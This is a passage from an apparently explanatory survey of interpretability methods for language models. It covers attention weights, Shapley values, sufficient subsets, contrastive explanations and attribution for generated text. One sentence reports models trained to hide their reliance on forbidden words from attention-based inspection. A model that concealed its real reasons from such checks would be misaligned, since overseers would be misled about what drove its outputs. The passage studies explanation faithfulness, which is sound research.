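Here θ contains the weights of the final layer, and σ converts that layer's output to a number between 0 and 1. The model computes exactly one attention weight per word as part of every prediction, so these weights may seem to show how much each word contributed to the prediction.

### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that reading in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully show which words are responsible for a prediction, the weights should agree with other importance measures, and substantially different weights should lead to different predictions.

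For the first test, they compared attention with gradients and leave-one-out scores. Their gradient measure amounts to the absolute value of gradient times input, calculated with the attention weights held fixed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. These are some of the average values:

| Task | BiLSTM: attention and gradients | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | No mixing of words: attention and gradients |
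|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (positive) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes (present) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Across all the tasks, the average agreement between attention and gradients in the BiLSTM ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Agreement was much higher in a simpler network that processes each word separately, shown in the last column. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the low agreement, because it mixes information between words before the model calculates the attention weights. A large weight on the hidden state at "time" may therefore reflect the word "waste" earlier in the sentence.

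Low agreement between attention and gradients doesn't by itself prove attention wrong, since gradient measures can also disagree with each other. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their comparison measures are not the ground truth and that how much agreement to require is subjective. But gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention.

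In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. For one negative film review, the original weights were highest on the word "waste", and the model's output was 0.01, close to the most negative value. They found other weights that were highest on "was" and gave almost the same output. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

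For example, suppose the final layer would give the hidden states at "waste", "time" and "was" the values −5, −3 and −4. Putting half the attention weight on each of "waste" and "time" gives −4, and so does putting all of it on "was". The output is 0.018 in both cases, even though the weight falls on entirely different words.

For each input, Jain and Wallace searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original weights while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The difference could range from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap, and for many inputs it came close to the maximum. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, where changing the weights did change the output. A few words in those notes are strong evidence of the disease, and the output probably depends on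 the weight they receive.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the second test. A component trained together with the rest of the network calculates the attention weights. Jain and Wallace bypassed it and inserted weights chosen separately for each input, but had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. It was also no surprise that many sets of weights gave the same result, because an average film review has about 179 words and the output is a single number.

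Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. The first tests whether a model needs attention by giving every word the same weight. On the diabetes task, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, from 0.775 to 0.706. On a news task, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. When attention makes so little difference, changing the weights can't show much about whether they explain predictions, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news tasks.

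The second test measured how much attention weights vary when the model is simply retrained from eight random starting points. The weights stayed surprisingly similar on short film-review sentences, but varied a lot on hospital notes for patients without diabetes. This makes the altered weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less remarkable.

Another test trained an adversary, a complete model rewarded for matching the original's predictions while using different attention weights:

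```
loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights
```

The number λ sets how strongly training favours different weights. The adversaries learned different weights and still predicted well. On film reviews, one reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.41 on the scale that ends at 0.69. This supports Jain and Wallace because it removes the objection that no model would produce such weights. But for the same change in predictions, the adversaries usually could not move the weights as far as the input-by-input search had.

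The remaining test gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this network too. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
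| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better than the ones the simple network learned, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. The adversary still scored 0.905 on film reviews with those weights, probably because its BiLSTM had moved the evidence to whichever positions got the weight. The test therefore shows that ordinary attention tends to mark words that are useful for the task, but not that the BiLSTM's prediction depended on those words, because a different network made the predictions in the test.

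Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on how explanation is defined. If an explanation is a plausible account of a decision, several can be acceptable, and researchers can judge them only through studies with people. If it has to show how responsible each word was for the prediction, finding very different attention weights for the same prediction is a problem. They accept that their own adversarial models should make anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" cautious.

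The altered attention weights show that the prediction would have been the same with other weights, but they don't describe what happened in the original run, because the model used its own weights. Those original weights therefore show how the network combined its hidden states, even when they are a poor guide to which words the prediction depended on.

### Choosing the question first

Bastings and Filippova noticed that most papers in the dispute were about the second question, which input words mattered most to a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Gradient, propagation and occlusion methods were designed to answer it. They usually cover the whole path from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe a single step after the model has mixed information from different words. Convenience is a weak argument for attention, since a gradient takes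 one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova ask why researchers who judge attention by how well it matches gradients don't use the gradients instead.

Other studies provide evidence from outside the original experiments. In one, researchers trained models to put little attention on forbidden words while still relying on them, so a developer who checked only the attention weights would miss that reliance. Machine translation is a fairer test for attention than text classification, because translation gets substantially worse without learned attention weights. Even in translation, another study found that saliency methods matched words with their translations better than attention did.

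Their argument is strong for this goal, but they decline to recommend a particular saliency method. They also allow that attention can suit other goals. In one experiment, people completed a task faster with the help of attention weights trained for the purpose.

### Attention after the dispute

The two sides of the 2019 dispute agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations, and by training adversarial models they confirmed that models can make the same predictions with different attention. Jain and Wallace had already conceded that a trained model might be unlikely to produce their altered weights, and that a prediction might have several plausible explanations. Their results don't conflict with the finding that ordinary attention marks useful words. The two sides still disagreed mainly about whether an explanation has to be the only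 one.

More experiments could not resolve the dispute over attention, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Later that year, Naim and Asher's *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* argued that the formal arguments against attention as explanation were incorrect. They isolated the components of attention that affect a transformer's output, which they called "efficient attention", and argued that these play a causal role in tasks that depend on context.

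Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models, calculate attention many times over, unlike the BiLSTM classifiers. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights each, so anyone who wants one score per word must first decide how to combine 144 sets.

Raw attention weights play a modest role in work from 2025 and 2026. All 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed used SHAP or LIME, and only one mentioned an attention-based method. Lee and colleagues repeat Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos's 2020 criticism that attention heatmaps often help researchers build intuitions but don't provide falsifiable claims. Newer methods tend to combine attention with other information, as Grad-ELLM does with gradients.

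## Shared credit, sufficient subsets and the choice of units

The dispute over attention left open whether one prediction can have several correct explanations. Camburu and colleagues argue that it can. Their two correct answers for Review 2 come from Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets, two popular kinds of explanation.

### Two correct answers for Review 2

A minimal sufficient subset is a set of features that alone yields the same output, and from which none can be dropped. A set S taken from input x qualifies if

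```
m(S) = m(x),   and   m(S′) ≠ m(x) for every smaller set S′ within S
```

Here m(S) is the model's output when the features outside S are deleted or blanked out. The model outputs 0.9 for Review 2, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", and the only minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good" together.

| Word | Shapley value | In the minimal sufficient subset? |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.417 | yes |
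| nice | 0.367 | no |
| very | 0.117 | yes |

The Shapley values give "nice" three times as much credit as "very", yet the subset includes "very" and leaves out "nice". Both results follow from the code. Shapley values average over many altered reviews, and "nice" often determines the score when "very" or "good" is missing. The subset describes the review as written, for which the program stops at its first line of code. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) calls the Shapley values a neighbourhood explanation and the subset a pointwise explanation. The two kinds often agree, as they do for "The movie was good", where both point to "good".

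Researchers have sometimes argued as if only one of the two, Shapley values or minimal sufficient subsets, could be right. Lundberg and Lee told people a story in which three players earned money according to the highest score among them. The scores were 5, 4 and 0, and participants divided the money 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. The minimal sufficient subset contains only the player who scored 5. Camburu and colleagues object that Lundberg and Lee reported neither the number of participants nor their instructions. The task in the story was also to divide money fairly, the problem Shapley values were invented to solve, so the result is little evidence of what people want from an explanation of a classifier.

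Methods that share credit can also disagree with each other. Suppose a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and 0 stands for a missing input. Integrated gradients credit only the first input, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Neither input alone produces the output of 1, so the minimal sufficient subset contains both. The subset shows that the function needs both inputs to produce this output, but only integrated gradients identify the one that limits it.

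### What each answer leaves out

In Review 1, "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". A model that adds 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" would have the same Shapley values but a different minimal sufficient subset. The adding model needs both words to reach 0.7, so its subset is "nice" and "good". In the four-line model, "good" is redundant, so the subset is "nice" alone.

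Sufficient subsets are worse than Shapley values at showing evidence that cancels out. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that rates a beer by adding up its scores for appearance, smell and taste. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", it adds 1, 0.6 and −0.6 and returns 1. "Amazing" and "appearance" are enough for that result, so the subset omits smell and taste, although the model used both. The Shapley values include all three aspects but don't show that smell and taste cancel exactly. They also give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model treats the aspects alike.

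A prediction can have several minimal sufficient subsets. When a similar model scores the taste in "Tastes good, refreshing", either "Tastes" and "good" or "Tastes" and "refreshing" yields the full 0.6. Many methods return only one such subset. The Shapley values of "good" and "refreshing" are 0.1 each, from which a reader can't tell that either word is enough alongside "Tastes".

Removing words can also make a subset sufficient for reasons that played no part in the original prediction. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" describes the smell. But if only "Tastes" and the second "amazing" remain, the model that scores taste applies that "amazing" to taste, the only aspect left, so the pair counts as sufficient. The Shapley values are more informative here, at 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second. In "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", the minimal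 sufficient subset for the smell score is "peculiar" and "smell", which is more sensible than the Shapley values, where "Tastes" gets more credit than "peculiar".

Camburu and colleagues therefore leave the choice to users and suggest that the two kinds of explanation may work best together. In Review 1, the subset shows that "nice" was enough for the prediction, and the Shapley values show that "good" affects the model's output when "nice" is absent.

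### When either word would have been enough

Philosophers call an event overdetermined if it had two causes and either would have been enough, as when two stones hit a window together and each would have broken it alone. Predictions can be overdetermined too. Suppose a model returns 1 if a review contains "nice" or "great", and 0 otherwise, and a review contains both. Each word is sufficient for the output but not necessary, because the model would still return 1 if the review contained only one of them. If the model instead required both words, each would be necessary but not sufficient.

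| | "Nice" or "great" is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Minimal sufficient subsets | "nice"; "great" | "nice" with "great" |
| Smallest deletions that change the output | "nice" with "great" | "nice"; "great" |

The Shapley values are identical for these two opposite rules. Leave-one-out separates them, but it gives both words a score of zero under the first rule, which suggests that neither word mattered. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) treats necessity and sufficiency as the building blocks of all successful explanations, and the table shows why a single score per word is a poor substitute for them.

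One remedy is to report every sufficient set. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls the result the complete reason, which joins all the minimal sufficient sets with "or". In its example, a program admits an applicant who passed the entrance exam, had applied before and had work experience. Passing the exam was enough with either of the other two facts. The same formula shows that failing the exam, or being a first-time applicant without work experience, would have reversed the decision. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) calls each such set of changed facts a necessary reason. The number of sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, but according to *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), the complete reason can still be compact and quick to compute for classifiers in a suitable form.

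Whether a prediction is overdetermined depends on how precisely we describe it. For example, it is overdetermined that Review 2 gets a positive score, but not that it gets exactly 0.9.

Even a complete list of sufficient sets does not show what the program checked. In Review 1, "nice" and "good" are each enough for a positive score, but the program never reached the line that tests for "good". Another program could look up all three phrases and return the highest score it finds. It would give the same output for every review, so no method that compares only inputs and outputs could distinguish the two programs.

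### Searching for sufficient subsets

Even a short text has too many subsets for practical methods to test them all. The method of Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, finds what they call sufficient input subsets. The user sets a threshold that the model's output must reach, and a mask stands for missing information, usually a feature's average value in the data. The search has four steps:

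1. Mask the feature whose loss lowers the output least. Repeat until no features are left, and record the order.
2. Restore the features in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. These features form the first subset.
3. Set that subset aside and repeat the first two steps with the remaining features.
4. Stop when the remaining features together no longer reach the threshold.

For Review 2, ignoring the filler words, the first step masks "nice", then "very", then "good". With a threshold of 0.9, the method returns only "very good", and with 0.6 it returns "good" and then "nice". With 0.7, it returns "very good" before "nice", even though "nice" is shorter and also reaches 0.7. Every feature in a returned subset is always needed for that subset to reach the threshold, but the search may miss the smallest subset. It also misses overlapping subsets, such as the two in "Tastes good,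 refreshing", because it never uses a feature twice.

Carter and colleagues found that the same number of top-ranked words from LIME or integrated gradients often failed to reach the threshold. This result was likely because their own method chooses words to reach it, so their test on DNA is stronger evidence. They examined 422 networks that predict whether a particular protein will bind to a stretch of DNA, and found that their subsets matched known binding patterns significantly better than those of the other methods did.

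The subsets can also reveal differences between models. For two networks that predicted a beer's aroma rating, a subset sufficient for one was usually insufficient for the other. One network often responded to general praise such as "very nice", while the other relied more on combinations such as "complex" with "aroma".

*Anchors*, a later method by the team behind LIME, tests a subset against many random replacements for the rest of the input instead of a single mask. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule A that keeps the prediction the same with high probability:

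```
P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A ) ≥ τ
```

Here x is the original input, z is a randomly altered copy, and τ is a threshold such as 0.95. Readers can see which other inputs a rule covers, but they can't tell from a positive LIME score for "not" in one sentence whether "not" will count as positive in the next. In a user study, people given anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people given linear explanations or none.

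### Sufficient for every possible input

Logic-based methods go further and require the output to stay the same for every possible replacement. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use two definitions, for "why?" and "why not something else?":

```
S is sufficient if   f(z) = f(x) for every input z that matches x on S
Y is contrastive if  f(z) ≠ f(x) for some input z that matches x outside Y
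```

In both cases they keep only sets from which no feature can be dropped. They warn that anchors may fail this stricter test.

In Review 1, the output is still 0.7 if a mask replaces everything except "nice". With random replacement words, it will almost always be 0.7. But changing the first "was" to "very" produces "very good" and raises the output to 0.9. To guarantee exactly 0.7, a logic-based explanation would have to hold several filler words in place as well as "nice", which makes it longer and harder to read.

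This definition is the basis for a sharp criticism of Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. They found models for which irrelevant features had larger Shapley values than relevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features:

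| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

They explain the output for the last row. Feature 1 guarantees the output of 1 whatever the value of feature 2, so only feature 1 is relevant. For the Shapley values, they average the output over the rows that match the known features. The average is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with feature 1 known and 1.25 with only feature 2 known. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The Shapley value of feature 2 is 0.25.

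Changing feature 1 is the only way to change this output, so reading that 0 as "feature 1 doesn't matter" would be a serious mistake. Shapley values divide the 0.25 by which the output exceeds the average among the features. The example proves that they don't measure sufficiency, which is a problem only if people use them for that purpose. Létoffé and colleagues think this use is common enough that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP.

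Their alternative keeps the Shapley formula but sets v(S) to 1 if the set S is sufficient and to 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then gets all the credit. For Review 2's output of 0.9, "very" and "good" would get 0.5 each and "nice" would get 0. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, scoring agreement from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of flower measurements to about 0 on handwritten digits. Checking every possible input is too slow for complex models, so the tool they used in these experiments checks only a sample, and its guarantee covers only that sample.

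### Subsets that make no sense to people

When researchers search real networks for small sufficient subsets, they often find nonsense. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a question as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

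| Task | Average words left | People's score on the original | People's score on the reduced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about a picture | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 1.5 | 76.4 | 27.7 |

The human scores in the last row cover only pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, while the word count covers all pairs. When people had to choose between a reduced version and the same number of random words, they split almost evenly on most tasks.

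Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because normal training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about meaningless fragments. They trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, but for questions about a paragraph, the shortest fragments that preserved the answer grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0. So the original fragments were at least partly a product of how the models handled unfamiliar input. The model answers the one-word question "did" with confidence, but that doesn't show that "did" was its reason for answering the full question.

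Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found something similar in networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as ships and birds. One network was right 92.5% of the time on full images, and just as often on the 5% of pixels left after masking the least important ones first. People shown 5% of the pixels were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, could recognise a pizza from pixels that mostly showed the plate and the table.

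Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the 5% subsets alone to test whether these pixels carried real information. These networks also reached 92.5% accuracy on subsets of new images, while networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached 50.3%. They conclude that the subsets contain genuine statistical patterns that occur throughout the dataset.

That conclusion is less secure because a network that had seen the full image chose the pixels. The pixels' positions could reveal that network's prediction, just as a single pixel's position revealed the digit in the L2X experiment. The comparison with random pixels doesn't rule this out, since random positions contain no information about the prediction. Networks trained on full images also did poorly on each other's subsets. One classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design reached only 25.8%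 on them. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that many different patterns can support the same classification. The result would also make sense if the positions encoded the prediction and only networks trained on the subsets had learned the code.

Other results do point to a weakness in the models. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them, which would normally make the subsets larger. When the researchers randomly hid 20% of the pixels during training and testing, the subsets grew, and accuracy rose by about 6 points on blurred or otherwise damaged images but fell slightly on ordinary ones.

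### Words, phrases and concepts

All these explanations also depend on what counts as one feature. In Review 2, treating "very good" as a single feature leaves only two players, and the Shapley values change:

| Features | Shapley values |
|---|---|
| "very", "good", "nice" | 0.117, 0.417, 0.367 |
| "very good", "nice" | 0.55, 0.35 |

The phrase gets slightly more than its two words together got as separate units (0.533), and "nice" gets slightly less, although the model and the review are the same. Leave-one-out scores change more. "Very" and "good" get 0.2 each as separate words but only 0.2 in total as a phrase, because "nice" keeps the model's score at 0.7 whether one or both of those words are missing.

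A phrase is a sensible unit here because the program tests for it, but the right grouping is harder to find in a neural network. One clue is the interaction between two features, which is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. If the review lacks "nice", then "very" and "good" add 0.9 together, against 0 and 0.6 separately, so their interaction is 0.3. If it lacks "very", then "good" and "nice" add 0.7 together, against 0.6 and 0.7 separately, so their interaction is −0.6. A positive interaction means the words work together, and a negative one means they can replace each other. Interactions also distinguish the two rules for "nice" and "great" that had identical Shapley values, because the interaction is −1 if either word is enough and 1 if both are required.

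Larger units can make an explanation easier to read, but they hide detail. If a whole sentence is one feature, its score can't show which word mattered. LIME scores images by patch, so it can't separate the effects of two details in the same patch.

A unit can also be a meaning instead of a piece of the input. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, point out that highlighting "trump" doesn't show whether the model treated it as a verb, a family name or part of a building's name. Their method, LACOAT, groups the model's internal representations of words in the training data into several hundred clusters, which they call latent concepts. For a new input, it picks the most important words using integrated gradients and finds the cluster that best fits each one. A language model then describes what the cluster has in common with the input.

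In one comparison, two models gave the same correct label for the same input, but the matching clusters differed. One model's cluster contained many words about finance and economics, while the other's contained mostly units of measurement. Highlighting words in the input could not have shown this difference. When the researchers altered the internal representation of the most important concept, the prediction changed in up to 46% of cases. Four annotators who judged 50 explanations generally found the clusters relevant and helpful, but the written descriptions mostly neither helped nor hindered them.

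LACOAT adds choices of its own. The user has to choose the number of clusters, and the method considers only words ranked highly by integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. If those scores miss a word, its concept won't appear in the explanation.

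## Which output is explained, and against which alternative

Someone who asks why Review 2 scored 0.9 usually had another score in mind, and which words in the review explain the 0.9 depends on that other score. Philosophers made the same point about explanations in general long before anyone applied it to classifiers.

### "Why P?" and "why P rather than Q?"

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He and Alan Garfinkel held that "why P?" is short for "why P rather than Q?", where Q is an alternative the asker often leaves unsaid. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) presents this idea to AI researchers and calls Q the "foil". In one of its examples, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window instead, or why Michael didn't open it. "Because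 the room was hot" answers only the first question.

People with different foils in mind need different explanations of the same event. In an example from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, an Indian farmer blames a famine on drought, while an official at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. The farmer may be comparing this year with wetter years, and the official may be comparing India with countries that had a drought but no famine.

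A foil also makes a question easier to answer. The philosopher Peter Lipton, whom Miller cites, argued that explaining why P happened rather than Q generally takes less than explaining P completely. The answer can leave out whatever P and Q have in common.

The four-line sentiment program can return only 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 or 0. Camburu and colleagues treat scores at least 0.1 apart as significantly different sentiments, so 0.7, 0.6 and 0 are all sensible foils for Review 2's 0.9. These are the smallest sets of words whose removal produces each of them:

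| Question | Words to remove | Phrase that then sets the score |
|---|---|---|
| Why 0.9 rather than 0.7? | "very", or "good" | "nice" |
| Why 0.9 rather than 0.6? | "very" and "nice" | "good" |
| Why 0.9 rather than 0? | "good" and "nice" | none |

The first answer doesn't include "nice", but the other two do. The table also helps explain why Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets disagreed about this review. The words in the minimal sufficient subset, "very good", are those in the first row, while the two words with the largest Shapley values, "good" and "nice", are those in the last row. Shapley values divide up the difference between the review's score and the score of an empty review, so they have a built-in foil of 0.

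For some foils, the explanation is in the program's code rather than in the review. The program returned 0.9 rather than −1 because none of its lines returns a negative number, so no edit to the review could make it return −1.

In *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988), Dennis Temple objects that the plain question and the contrastive one, properly understood, are equivalent. On this view, "P rather than Q" means only "P and not Q". Review 2 poses a problem for this view. The program returns a single number, so "it returned 0.9 and not 0.7" is true in the same cases as "it returned 0.9 and not 0", yet different words explain why it returned 0.9 rather than 0.7 and why it returned 0.9 rather than 0.

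Temple could reply that the full answer to "why 0.9?" is the same whatever the foil. A table of the outputs for all eight combinations of the three words would answer all three questions, and the foil only picks out the rows the asker wants to see. That seems right, but for most texts the full table would be far too long to read. Someone has to choose which rows to report, and the foil gives a reason for that choice.

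Researchers have mostly left this choice unstated. In *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, Shen and Huang (2021) compared 218 papers on explaining language-processing models with a bank of 43 questions that users might ask about an AI system. Sixteen of the questions were about what a system did not or could not do, such as why it predicted P instead of Q. Only three papers focused on explanations that could answer such questions, while about 44% highlighted features of the input. The comparison is rough because Shen and Huang matched each paper to questions by the format of its explanations.

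They also point out that users may not state the foil clearly. A user who asks "Why did the AI system choose to hire Person X?" may want to know why it didn't reject X, or why it didn't hire Y.

### Contrastive importance scores

A language model computes a score for every token that could come next. To build a foil into an importance score, one can explain the difference between two of these scores instead of explaining one of them. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three existing methods in this way:

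```
gradient length:       ‖ ∇_i [q(t) − q(f)] ‖
gradient times input:  ∇_i [q(t) − q(f)] · x_i
erasure:               [q(t) − q(t without i)] − [q(f) − q(f without i)]
```

Here q(t) is the model's score for the token it predicted, q(f) is its score for the foil, x_i is the embedding of word i, and ∇_i is the gradient with respect to that embedding. For the last two methods, a word's contrastive score is its ordinary score for the prediction minus its ordinary score for the foil, so a word that supports both equally gets 0.

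In their main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because it rules out "bark" and "barks", but it supports "crying" and "walking" just as well. An explanation of why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" points to "dog", while an explanation of why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking" points to "stop", which suggests that the dog is doing something unwelcome.

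Some invented numbers show how erasure would produce this result:

| Erased word | Fall in score for "barking" | Fall in score for "crying" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| from | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| dog | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| stop | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

"From" has the largest effect on "barking", but "dog" has by far the largest effect on the choice between "barking" and "crying".

Specifying a foil matters less when a classifier has only two classes. The two probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other equally, and an ordinary score for one class is already a comparison with the other. GPT-2, by contrast, has tens of thousands of possible output tokens, and evidence that rules out one may not help rule out another.

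Yin and Neubig tested their scores on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the ungrammatical "Many teenagers were helping herself". The word "teenagers" determines which pronoun is correct, so a good explanation should rank it highly. Contrastive scores generally identified the deciding words better than ordinary scores did, across five kinds of grammatical rule and for both GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. Ordinary scores didn't always beat random numbers. In most cases, contrast helped more when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

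This test assumes that the models follow the rule a linguist would cite. If GPT-2 predicted "themselves" from some other cue, a faithful explanation would score lower for showing that cue.

A second test measured whether the explanations help people predict the model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. Each student judged 400 examples, and the model was right in half of them.

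| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrast added about 1.5 points to each method. Yin and Neubig report that these gains are statistically significant, but the gains are small, and the students did little better than chance when GPT-2 was wrong. Contrast had a much larger effect on opinion for erasure, raising the share of explanations that students found useful by 18 points.

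A model with tens of thousands of outputs has almost as many foils for each prediction, but many of these foils have similar explanations. Yin and Neubig explained predictions of common target words against 10,000 foils each, then grouped the foils by the similarity of their explanations. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers", so GPT-2 seems to use much the same evidence to rule out all the feminine pronouns. When GPT-2 chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, the cause was often a gender-neutral name, or names and pronouns of the other gender earlier in the text.

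### Edits that change the label

A minimal edit answers the same kind of question by changing the input instead of assigning scores. The user names the foil, and the method looks for the smallest change to the text that makes the model output the foil. Changing "very good" to "quite good" in Review 2 lowers the model's output to 0.7, which explains why the review got 0.9 rather than 0.7.

MiCE, which Alexis Ross, Ana Marasović and Matthew Peters introduced in 2021, automates the search for edits that change a text classifier's label to the foil. It masks the words with the highest gradient scores, and a language model trained as an editor fills the gaps with text that suits the foil. The method then searches for the smallest share of masked words that still changes the label. Because the replacements are fluent, the edited text is usually more natural than text with gaps.

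Edits can also reveal that something is missing. Review 1, "The movie was good, it was actually nice", scored 0.7. No deletion will raise that to 0.9, but inserting "very" before "good" will. The review scored 0.7 rather than 0.9 because it doesn't contain "very good". Highlights can't show this, since they only mark words already in the review.

However, a single edit gives only one possible explanation. Changing "good" to "bad" in Review 2 also gives 0.7, so a reader who sees only the edit to "very" might conclude that "good" made no difference.

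### Which part of a generated text is the output

A review classifier produces one output per review. A chatbot's answer may contain hundreds of tokens, and the model computes a separate prediction for each of them from the prompt and all the tokens it has already written:

```
p(answer | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × p(y₃ | prompt, y₁, y₂) × …
```

An explanation could target one token, a sentence or the whole answer. The model's earlier tokens complicate this because they are both its outputs and inputs to its next prediction.

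*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Integrated gradients for the token "noir" give most of the credit to "Le chien est", because those words help the model predict the next token. To find which part of the prompt "noir" came from, the method can hold these three words fixed and divide the credit among the words of the prompt only. Most of the credit then goes to "black".

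Confusing the two can lead a developer to misdiagnose an error. Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a false statement. The scores for that statement fall mostly on the preceding words of the summary, so the developer concludes that the document did not contribute to the error. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The developer would have to hold the summary so far fixed and score only the document to find out which passage, if any, contributed.

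Nguyen measured the effect on 120 factual questions with OLMoE, an open language model. On average, 29% of the credit went to the model's own earlier tokens, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt, and the rest to formatting tokens. Holding the earlier tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and only 56% of the top five stayed the same.

Even for a single token, the explanation depends on which score is explained. Nguyen explained the same tokens using their raw score, before its conversion into a probability, and using the logarithm of that probability. The two resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens had a correlation of only 0.57. The choice of score also determines whether the explanation compares the token with its alternatives. A token's raw score can rise while its probability falls, if the scores of its competitors rise more. The gradient of the log-probability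 is the gradient of the token's raw score minus a weighted average of the raw-score gradients for all tokens, so it compares the token with every alternative at once.

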